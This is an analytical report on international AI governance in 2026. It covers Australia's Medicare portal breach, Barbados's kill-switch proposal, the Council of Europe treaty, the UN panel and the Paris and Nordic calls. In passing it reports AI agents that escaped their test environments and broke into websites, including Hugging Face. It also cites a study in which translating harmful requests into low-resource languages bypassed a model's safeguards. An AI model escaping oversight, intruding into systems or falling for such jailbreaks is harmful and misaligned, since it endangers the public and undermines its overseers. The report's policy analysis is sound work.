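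It is much less certain that the United States broke international law. Nothing public suggests that American officials knew about the Medicare breach before Australia did, which makes the case different from that of the mines off Albania. Australia would have to argue that they ought to have known because they should have been supervising OpenAI's tests. That argument became stronger after the Hugging Face attack. Washington could answer that it was a victim too. Rogue agents had also entered Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). Albanese met Trump in New York that week but declined to say whether he had raised the breach. He had already joined more than 20 countries in a Nordic-led call for control of frontier AI.

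Australia was responsible for its own server. The flaw let a stranger run instructions from a public page, and Kwon said the breach was "not super-sophisticated". The agent's failure at the Institute of Health and Welfare shortly before suggests that ordinary defences can sometimes stop such an agent, though the two systems may differ in ways that nobody has published. Services Australia's portal held no patient records. If it had, ministers could hardly have claimed to be surprised by the breach, because they had already issued an advisory about neglected security basics.

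### What Australia could do by itself

Services Australia could have taken most of the steps that would have protected the portal without a treaty or help from OpenAI. It could have looked for flaws in every public website and set alarms for unexpected new files. It also needed a faster way to receive warnings, because its security operations centre works day and night but staff checked the mailbox for outside tips once a day. Burke said that the usual time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack on it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, a daily check can be too slow.

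The institute also needs more money to test agents properly. Its A$29.8 million must last four years. In the week before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day on reviewing its agents' past behaviour. At that rate, the institute's whole budget would pay for about six weeks of that review. Australia could share the work with other countries' institutes, but it would still need people who could read an incident report and decide which agencies to warn.

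Australia also has commercial leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main customers of large data centres that developers want to build there, and both are waiting for approval. The government could make prompt incident reports and access for evaluators conditions of that approval. In an October letter to Albanese, the committee proposed a similar condition, under which companies that train frontier models in Australia would give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, early access to them, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

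Ministers also want the investment, which gives them a reason not to press the companies hard. A condition on training in Australia would not have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal unless OpenAI had trained it there. To cover models trained abroad, Australia would have to attach the same conditions to selling AI services to Australians, and accept that some companies might sell them elsewhere first.

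## Barbados and the states that lack the means to protect their citizens

Australia had an AI safety institute, a cyber intelligence agency and some influence over American developers, who wanted data centres there. Barbados has much less capacity and influence. It has about 280,000 people, according to WiredJA's *Former CARICOM Chair, Barbados Prime Minister Mia Amor Mottley*, and no company there builds frontier models. Its government has to protect people from systems that foreign companies design, sell and can change at any time.

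On 23 November 2026 Prime Minister Mia Mottley and Guterres hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the UN expected only calls to action and pledges, and the hosts did not try to negotiate an agreement. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, explained the choice of venue to Goldberg in the interview *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He said debates on AI safety often centre on the countries that build the most advanced systems, but risks arise wherever people use AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

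A cyberattack could spread quickly in Barbados. In June 2026 its central bank launched BiMPay, a payment system that moves money between accounts within ten seconds at any hour. Writeups 24's *Barbados becomes 1st Caribbean country to launch instant digital payment system* (2026) reports that BiMPay connected six commercial banks, three credit unions, the stock exchange and the government's Accountant General. An intruder who got into one bank at night could send stolen money to the others before its staff woke up. At the launch Mottley said the country did not have enough skilled people.

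### A right to switch off the supplier

In Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. allAfrica (2026) quotes her as saying the switch "has to be a condition of the sale".

The government could fairly easily cut off an AI service in its own systems if the contract let officials suspend the service without a penalty, and if officials held the digital keys that their software uses to reach the supplier's servers. Cancelling the keys would stop the service. To cut off private customers, such as banks, the government would need a law that lets it order the supplier to stop serving Barbados, or order internet providers to block the supplier's addresses, though determined users could still get round a block.

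The switch would not work on a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers, nor would it stop an agent that a developer operates from abroad. Services Australia had not bought the agent that entered its Medicare portal, so no condition of sale would have kept the agent out. The switch therefore protects Barbados from a malfunctioning product but would do little to protect the bank in the other question.

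Cutting off a faulty model might also do more harm than the fault itself if hospitals relied on the model to book appointments and order drugs. The government would have to make important users keep a manual alternative and practise with it, or ministers would hesitate to use their power to cut models off.

Larger states are considering similar controls. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, the Bank of England is examining whether regulators need a way to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a crash. Sellers and their home governments can already cut off buyers, as American export controls did to Australian researchers in June 2026, and Mottley wants buyers to have the same power.

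### Making a developer pay

A contract could oblige a developer to compensate its customers, but the bank in Mottley's example may not be a customer. It would then have to sue for negligence, probably in Barbados, and persuade a court in the developer's home country to enforce the judgment. American courts can refuse if they think the foreign court had no authority over the company. The bank would also need to know whose agent broke in. Australia learned this in its own case only because OpenAI told it.

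Barbados could remove one obstacle by making developers liable for damage by their agents even if nobody had been careless. Governments accepted a similar rule for spacecraft in a 1972 treaty, which requires a state to pay for any damage on the ground from an object it launches into space. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million. Canada could deal directly with another government, and nobody disputed whose satellite it was, but Barbados would have neither advantage with a private company's agent.

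Insurance might work better than a lawsuit. Gill suggested insurance schemes as one way to handle the risks that remain after other precautions. Caribbean governments, including Barbados, already belong to a regional scheme that pays out after a hurricane if losses estimated from wind speed and similar data pass an agreed level. Nobody has to prove fault, so the money arrives quickly. For a cyberattack, however, an insurer would have to investigate each claim or rely on a different measure, such as the number of hours a payment system was down. Barbados could require each large supplier to buy cover for the damage its agents do, but it could impose this only on companies that sell there.

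### Testing before and after a purchase

Guterres told the summit that countries should be able to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions, according to WAM (2026). For example, a health ministry could collect a few hundred questions its clinics receive, have doctors write acceptable answers, and test each product on them before buying. It would need to repeat the test afterward, because a supplier can update a model on its own servers without the buyer noticing. The contract could require notice of each update and let the ministry return to the old version if the new one did worse.

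Such tests need local experts and some time, but no access to the inside of a model. They can find bad medical advice, but they probably won't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon or can break out of a test. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports the finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Barbados would have to rely on larger states for those assessments.

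Barbados cannot rely on them for language. Barbadians speak Bajan, a creole, as well as English, and allAfrica reports that AI models do much worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) cites a Gates Foundation report that leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak. Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, describes medical translations into and out of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned smallpox into syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticide".

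In a language test, native speakers write the questions, because questions translated from English miss how patients actually talk. They also mark the answers, and officials compare the error rate with the rate in English. A second set of questions should be dangerous ones that the model ought to refuse. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have since released newer models, but the UN panel still finds that people can bypass protections more easily in some of these languages.

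This weakness matters to rich countries too, because a criminal in London can translate a request into Zulu with free software. A small state that tests models in its own languages would therefore produce information that developers and larger governments need, whereas few of Mottley's other demands offer them anything in return.

### What a small buyer can bargain with

If every person in Barbados paid $20 a month for a chatbot, the country would spend about $67 million a year. In February 2026, Guterres said that $3 billion was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). On that basis, Barbados could provide at most about 0.02% of that company's revenue. A developer that disliked a condition set by Barbados could leave and lose very little revenue.

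Mottley also wants the technology. In May 2026 she said that Barbados should become a global testbed for innovation, according to Barbados Today's *Leaders urged to reject ‘small-island limits’ at Possibility Summit* (2026). Her eagerness makes it harder for Barbados to threaten to refuse a product. But a testbed is valuable to a developer that wants to study a product across a whole country, so Barbados could ask for incident reports and a cut-off clause in exchange. It would then at least be setting the terms of its own experiment. In July Guterres complained of an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

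Small states can also buy together, as several in the eastern Caribbean do with medicines. The 15 members of the Caribbean Community have more than 16 million people, though over half live in Haiti and have little to spend on AI. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) suggests adding provisions on AI to existing trade agreements, which would spare these countries a separate negotiation. But they do not always agree about the problem. After Mottley warned in August 2025 that the Caribbean risked being "recolonised", a minister in Trinidad and Tobago dismissed the concern, according to Guardian Media's *Minister rejects Barbados PM's concerns about recolonisation through AI* (2025).

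Barbados's cheapest option is to rely on a larger market's leverage over AI companies. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. If the EU enforced such a condition, Barbados could copy it, and a company that already complied in Europe would have little reason to refuse. Barbados could also require suppliers to withdraw any model that the European Commission has ordered off the European market. Caribbean regulators already use larger agencies' decisions to speed up their review of some medicines. But these rules would depend on enforcement abroad, and Europeans may not care about the same risks.

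### How unequal attention and capacity are

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the United Nations and found that seven countries were parties to all of them and 118 to none. One of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so only G7 members could be parties to all seven. Several of the others came from groups such as the OECD and the G20, or from summits whose hosts chose the guests. The count also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions, which were open to almost every country. It therefore reflects which countries were invited as well as which were interested.

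Guterres also said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He can hardly have meant this literally, because the General Assembly had adopted both of its 2024 resolutions on AI by consensus. But the figure does suggest that many governments came once somebody invited them. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi supports the same conclusion, since 88 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*.

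The gap in capacity is harder to close than the gap in attendance. Gill cited the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which counted 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams receive warnings about cyberattacks, pass them on and help victims contain the damage. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so at least 19 probably have no team. If OpenAI found that one of its agents had entered a ministry's computer systems in one of those countries, it might not know whom to warn.

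The number of teams does not measure their quality, and income is only part of the explanation. The World Bank classes Barbados as a high-income country, but its small population limits how many specialists it can train and keep. The United Arab Emirates is also fairly small but has much more money. It has built its own family of models, Falcon, including one for the Emirati dialect, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

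### Whether such states are apathetic

World leaders' speeches suggest that governments are paying more attention to AI. Gill counted three countries that mentioned AI at the General Assembly in 2017, close to 50 in 2025 and 135 in 2026, out of 193 members. He linked their concern to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites. But mentioning AI in a speech doesn't commit a government to anything, and some of the 135 may have mainly wanted investment.

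Negotiations and regional meetings are better evidence because governments have to send people to them. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN. EIN Presswire's *Caribbean Voices Shape the Future of Ethical AI at Regional Summit* (2026) reports that Barbados sent a delegation to a Latin American and Caribbean meeting on AI ethics in June 2026. Fourteen countries, including Guinea, Rwanda and Trinidad and Tobago, had nominated institutions to a UN network for building AI capacity by the time of the discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The network now has 27 centres.

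"Apathetic" is therefore the wrong word for Barbados, and probably for most of the 118. It may still be right for some governments, and a lack of money can hide a lack of interest. It would be unfair to blame Barbados for not testing whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons, but a government does deserve blame if it has not put a cut-off clause in its own contracts or checked that its hospitals keep backups. A government can take both steps without a foreign power's consent, and both would also protect people from ordinary failures.

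International bodies can review Barbados's conduct more easily than that of the United States or China. A Barbadian can complain to the UN Human Rights Committee after the national courts reject the claim, and Barbados has accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has ruled against it twice over the death penalty.

### The Panel's brief and the unfunded fund

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on capacity-building the day before the summit. Its main point is that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found documented benefits from task-specific applications in health and agriculture. It also found that access to AI is not enough without expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the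 ability to evaluate systems. Its examples include national training programmes, shared computing and locally developed language resources.

This is sensible advice for a country of 280,000 people, which could afford a language test but not a frontier model. However, the brief is mostly about how to benefit from AI, and a good crop-disease app will not help a government whose payment system is under attack. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) raises a separate problem, which is that the Panel's July report warned about developers assessing their own systems but relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. A state without its own testers cannot correct for this reliance.

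Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to pay for this work. The UN's advisory body proposed a fund in 2024, and in 2025 he sent the General Assembly a report on voluntary ways to finance it. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". His list did not include safety testing, though in Bridgetown he presented the fund as a way to help countries manage risks.

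No donor has come forward publicly. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the hosts' closing call sought about $3 billion in initial pledges but named no contributors and contained no firm commitments. The hosts also called on states to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks. The article found no evidence of American or Chinese support for the call.

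Even if fully financed, the fund would be modest. Divided equally among the 134 countries in Oweke's bloc, $3 billion would give each about $22 million, roughly what Australia has given its AI Safety Institute for four years. But the institute only has to test models and advise officials, while the fund would also have to pay for training, data and computers. Other money is larger or closer to arriving, but its sponsors intend it for development. BABL AI's *UAE Announces $1 Billion 'AI for Development' Initiative at G20 Summit* (2025) reports that the United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa in November 2025. African governments also plan a $60 billion fund, which ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* describes as a mixture of public, private and philanthropic capital.

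McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that this approach could make poorer countries more dependent, because it relies on large technology companies for infrastructure and expertise. The objection applies to Mottley's cut-off clause. If a company donated the computers, trained the staff and ran the hospitals' software, a health minister would find it very hard to cut that company off. Money for response teams and local testers carries less of this risk, and $3 billion would go further if the fund paid for them first.

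## The attempt to set common standards, from the Council of Europe to the United Nations

Barbados would not have to bargain with AI developers over each condition of sale if every country that hosts them applied the same rules. Governments have been trying to write common rules since 2022. So far they have produced one treaty, a UN panel and conference, two declarations and a plan for a framework, but the United States and China have committed themselves to very little of this.

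### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its 46 members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it that day.

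Each party to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect how severe and how likely a harm is, and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, the state must require tests before a system is first used and again after major changes. Each party must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but a government can satisfy this duty by considering a ban and deciding against it.

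These duties apply in full only to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. American negotiators resisted a treaty that would have treated every company the same way, and the compromise lets each state choose whether to apply the treaty's rules to other companies or take "other appropriate measures". Each state must declare its choice. A developer that sells a chatbot to the public is not acting for the government, so a state could leave it under a voluntary code and declare that code an appropriate measure. Other parties could object that a code without sanctions doesn't address the risks, but they would have no agreed standard to cite.

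The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights. An intelligence agency could therefore use a frontier model to break into foreign networks without carrying out any of the risk assessments the treaty requires.

The treaty also excludes research and development until a system is available for use, unless a test could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception could matter for the breaches of summer 2026. To apply the EU's AI Act to them, officials have to argue about whether it covers tests at all, while under the treaty they would argue about whether the test endangered anybody's rights. A test in which an agent could reach patient records would clearly do so. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would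 be a weaker case, because the portal held only statistics.

Each state that joins the Council of Europe's AI treaty must report to a conference of the parties within two years, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public bodies and companies. It must also have an independent domestic body that checks whether it complies. No international court or inspector enforces the treaty, and states are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation. But a government may find its own report uncomfortable to write. In February 2026 Britain's AI minister could not tell Parliament whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps in the law. If Britain ratified the treaty, it would need to find out for its first report, due within two years.

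These duties take effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified the treaty, and they bind only the states that have ratified. At the end of 2025, more than a year after the signing ceremony in Vilnius, the treaty still did not have the five ratifications it needed. A state that has signed but not ratified need only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. The United States signed under Biden but is very unlikely to ratify under Trump, whose officials have opposed international rules on AI.

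### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025), it did so without a vote, which means that no member insisted on one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* explains that the Panel's experts write an annual report drawing together existing research. The Assembly wanted the report to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers that ends with a summary by its chairs instead of a decision.

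American support did not last. When the Assembly came to appoint the experts in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote, and the other members approved the list overwhelmingly (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The United States had already changed its position on military AI. It supported a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying that it could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

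The Panel cannot demand documents from a developer or tell a government what to do, but it can make ignorance harder to plead. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that, as the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the Panel described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Any minister could read that account for free. A government that claimed in 2027 that nobody had warned it would be in much the same position as Istanbul's city council, which had received the experts' report on methane.

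### The Nordic call

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short statement on the most advanced models. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders, who represent 20 states and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. They called for:

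1. companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks;
2. governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
3. UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

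It is odd to ask companies for mandatory testing, because a company can promise to test its own models but only a legislature can force a reluctant competitor to do the same. The leaders could have promised to pass laws requiring testing in their own countries. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the call nine months after his government dropped its plan to make testing compulsory.

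Albanese's signature also shows how hard it will be to share incident reports. His office already knew about the Medicare breach when his name appeared on the Nordic call, but he did not tell the public until three days later. He may have had good reasons for the delay, but a reporting system would need a deadline for governments to report incidents, and the call sets none.

The proposed institution is the most ambitious but least developed part of the call. The call is not binding, does not create an agency and does not specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). European and Californian lawmakers based their thresholds on computing power. If UN members did not want to do the same, somebody would have to test models for dangerous abilities.

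The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence in its headline, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported on 24 September that France still had not signed. ChannelNews suggested that the absent governments might prefer to launch their own text, which France did in November. Global Issues reported that 32 states and the Commission had signed the Nordic call by 20 November. That figure came from Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who did not name the twelve new signatories, so it doesn't show whether France was among them.

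### From the Security Council to Paris

On 23 September France, as president of the UN Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for loss of control, a system for reporting incidents, and a way for states to check that others were keeping their commitments.

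The Security Council can impose a duty on every UN member, whether or not that member agrees. In 2004, in Resolution 1540, it ordered all states to adopt laws to stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could pass a similar resolution on AI models that help people make such weapons. That would take nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto it. Amodei's ban has a chance because none of the five wants terrorists to have biological weapons. A permanent member would probably veto a duty to let foreigners verify what American or Chinese models can do.

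France's text followed on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published the same text on Government.nl, with a list of signatories, as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and set up a public repository, which could hold testing tools and methods. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This last promise is a useful addition because the summer's breaches happened during internal tests.

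Other parts of the Paris Call are weaker. Governments committed to giving whistleblowers confidential channels, but they only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Such laws would help Australia and Barbados most. Developers promised to support independent evaluation where appropriate and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company that gives evaluators little access today could keep its promise without changing anything. The signatories saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with serious incidents.

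The strongest sentence in the Paris Call is a commitment to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, throughout a model's life and with independent evaluation. This commitment adds nothing where a government has neglected to set standards, because companies there have none to comply with. The EU has some in its AI Act, while the United States has a voluntary accord and Britain has no binding rules for frontier developers.

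The signatories also listed earlier efforts they were building on, including the Nordic call, a G7 meeting and the September session of the Security Council. They did not mention the Council of Europe's treaty, although several of them had signed it and it is the only binding instrument among these efforts.

Reports differ on how many states signed in Paris. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Government.nl adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, lists those three as participants in the meeting but not as signatories, so either the Dutch list includes participants who had not signed, or the three signed soon after the first count. By 20 November Gill put the total at 17. Japan's prime minister, Sanae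 Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The counts of companies differ by only one. Government.nl lists nine, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and Stanciuc lists the same nine plus Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Gill also gave a figure of ten on 20 November. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had all signed the White House accord in September, are on neither list. The United States and China did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

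CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, told Stanciuc that the Paris Call lacks force. The criticism is fair, because the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk, and Libnanews notes that the Élysée announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. The Paris Call would gain some force if the EU wrote into law the condition of sale that Macron proposed in Bridgetown.

### The framework that Guterres wants within a year

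At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, where Barbados pressed for its kill switch, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres wants the framework to include every country and thinks international oversight is necessary to keep humanity in control of AI. Three days earlier, Gill had said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, with independent and credible oversight behind it.

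Such oversight probably wouldn't work without a treaty. Without one, overseers could study countries that invited them and publish what they found, but a government that refused would break no rule. They might still be useful to Barbados, which would gain from an outside opinion on its hospitals and payment system, but they would be much less useful against a government with something to hide.

A voluntary framework can later acquire legal force. NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and Colorado's AI Act of 2024, since replaced, gave a defence to companies that corrected their violations and followed the framework. A small state could copy the UN's version into its own law instead of paying lawyers to write one. Judges could use it too, since under the ICJ's climate opinion compliance with international rules is part of due diligence.

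The deadline is short, given that a much smaller group of states took about two years to negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to press states on it.

### The vote on the Russian draft

The day after the summit, the Second Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) takes the vote count from a UN press release of 25 November and gives that as the date of the vote. But the vote seems to have taken place on the 24th. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, appeared at 04:49 UTC on the 25th, when it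 was still the evening of the 24th in New York. Sputnik also gives 42 abstentions rather than 47.

Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, supports the Panel and the Dialogue, and says that states should respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, and calls for developing countries to have more access to the technology.

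Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said that supporters of the measure wanted to build their digital future without a handful of states and corporations dictating to them. He accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in creating the technology and setting its rules. Brazil, India and China also voted in favour.

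The opponents gave several reasons, which EconoTimes reports:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had begun its substantive discussions.
- The United Kingdom said that the need for a vote proved there was no consensus.
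- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate any existing process.

None of these arguments addressed how to test a dangerous model or who should report an escaped agent. Norway, which had asked UN members in September to explore a new institution for AI, voted against the draft, as did Japan and Switzerland. Many of the 57 accepted the Panel and the Dialogue, which the Assembly had set up without a vote, but objected to Russia rewriting the terms a year later. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the existing mandates of both bodies.

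Zambia's reason for abstaining had the most to do with protecting people. Zambia said nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. Countries that cannot attend will have little influence on standards their citizens may have to rely on.

The General Assembly will consider the draft in December. Even if it passes, it will only be a recommendation, like nearly all Assembly resolutions.

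### What consensus did to the talks on autonomous weapons

Britain's objection implies that a text on AI should have everybody's agreement. A similar requirement had just hindered negotiations in Geneva. On 21 November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, ended a week of talks on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

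The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. Russian objections about procedure had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the talks, called the agreement a "concrete result". Human Rights Watch thought that governments were putting off the problem while the weapons improved.

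Majority voting produces a very different result on autonomous weapons. In 2023 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on them by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. But the resolution only asked for views and a report, so governments could support it without giving anything up.

The Geneva rule has sometimes worked. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Few generals thought they needed such lasers, so agreement was easy. When military powers wanted to keep a weapon, other states negotiated bans outside the convention, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Since 2025 five European countries worried about Russia have withdrawn from the mine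 ban.

Governments that want common AI standards must choose between requiring consensus and going ahead with a willing majority. Consensus lets the United States or Russia keep the standards vague. A willing majority can set strict standards, but they may not cover the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models. The majority could still regulate what those companies sell in its own markets, as the EU does. Countries that banned landmines could not reach foreign producers this way.

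### Enforcing the law that already exists

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the Nordic leaders chose the wrong remedy. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said in a news agency report carried by cash.ch that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies would carry on in the meantime. In his view, the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and the laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. He argued that the recklessness would soon stop if chief executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

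He is right about speed. The EU's AI Office began questioning developers within weeks of gaining its powers, while diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. He is also right that several of the governments calling for new rules have not used the ones they already have.

The laws against computer attacks are less useful than he suggests, however, because the main American statute, like its British and Australian counterparts, targets people who knowingly break in. Prosecutors would need a new offence, such as the one Australian officials are considering. Enforcement by Brussels or Washington also leaves out most of the world. Barbados cannot imprison an American executive, and if American officials decide not to enforce their own laws, Barbadians cannot make them.

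International agreement can be quick when the subject is narrow. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The Soviet Union signed it, and it came into force in October. The convention set no rules for building reactors, and every country could imagine being downwind of an accident.

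A similar treaty on AI incidents would deal with the failure that left Australia uninformed for twelve weeks. The United States and China have already agreed to discuss a channel for reporting serious incidents, and the Nordic and Paris texts both favour sharing reports. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would accept a legal duty to report. The main obstacle would be military, because a government might have to disclose what its own agents had done in another country's networks and would probably insist on an exemption.

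### Whether common standards would prevent neglect

Common standards would most help governments that have not looked at the problem, because a country required to report on AI risk would have to assign at least one official to study it. Standards would also help governments that have looked at the problem but lack the means to act. If the Paris signatories build their public repository of tests and results, a health ministry in Barbados could use evaluations that it could not have carried out itself.

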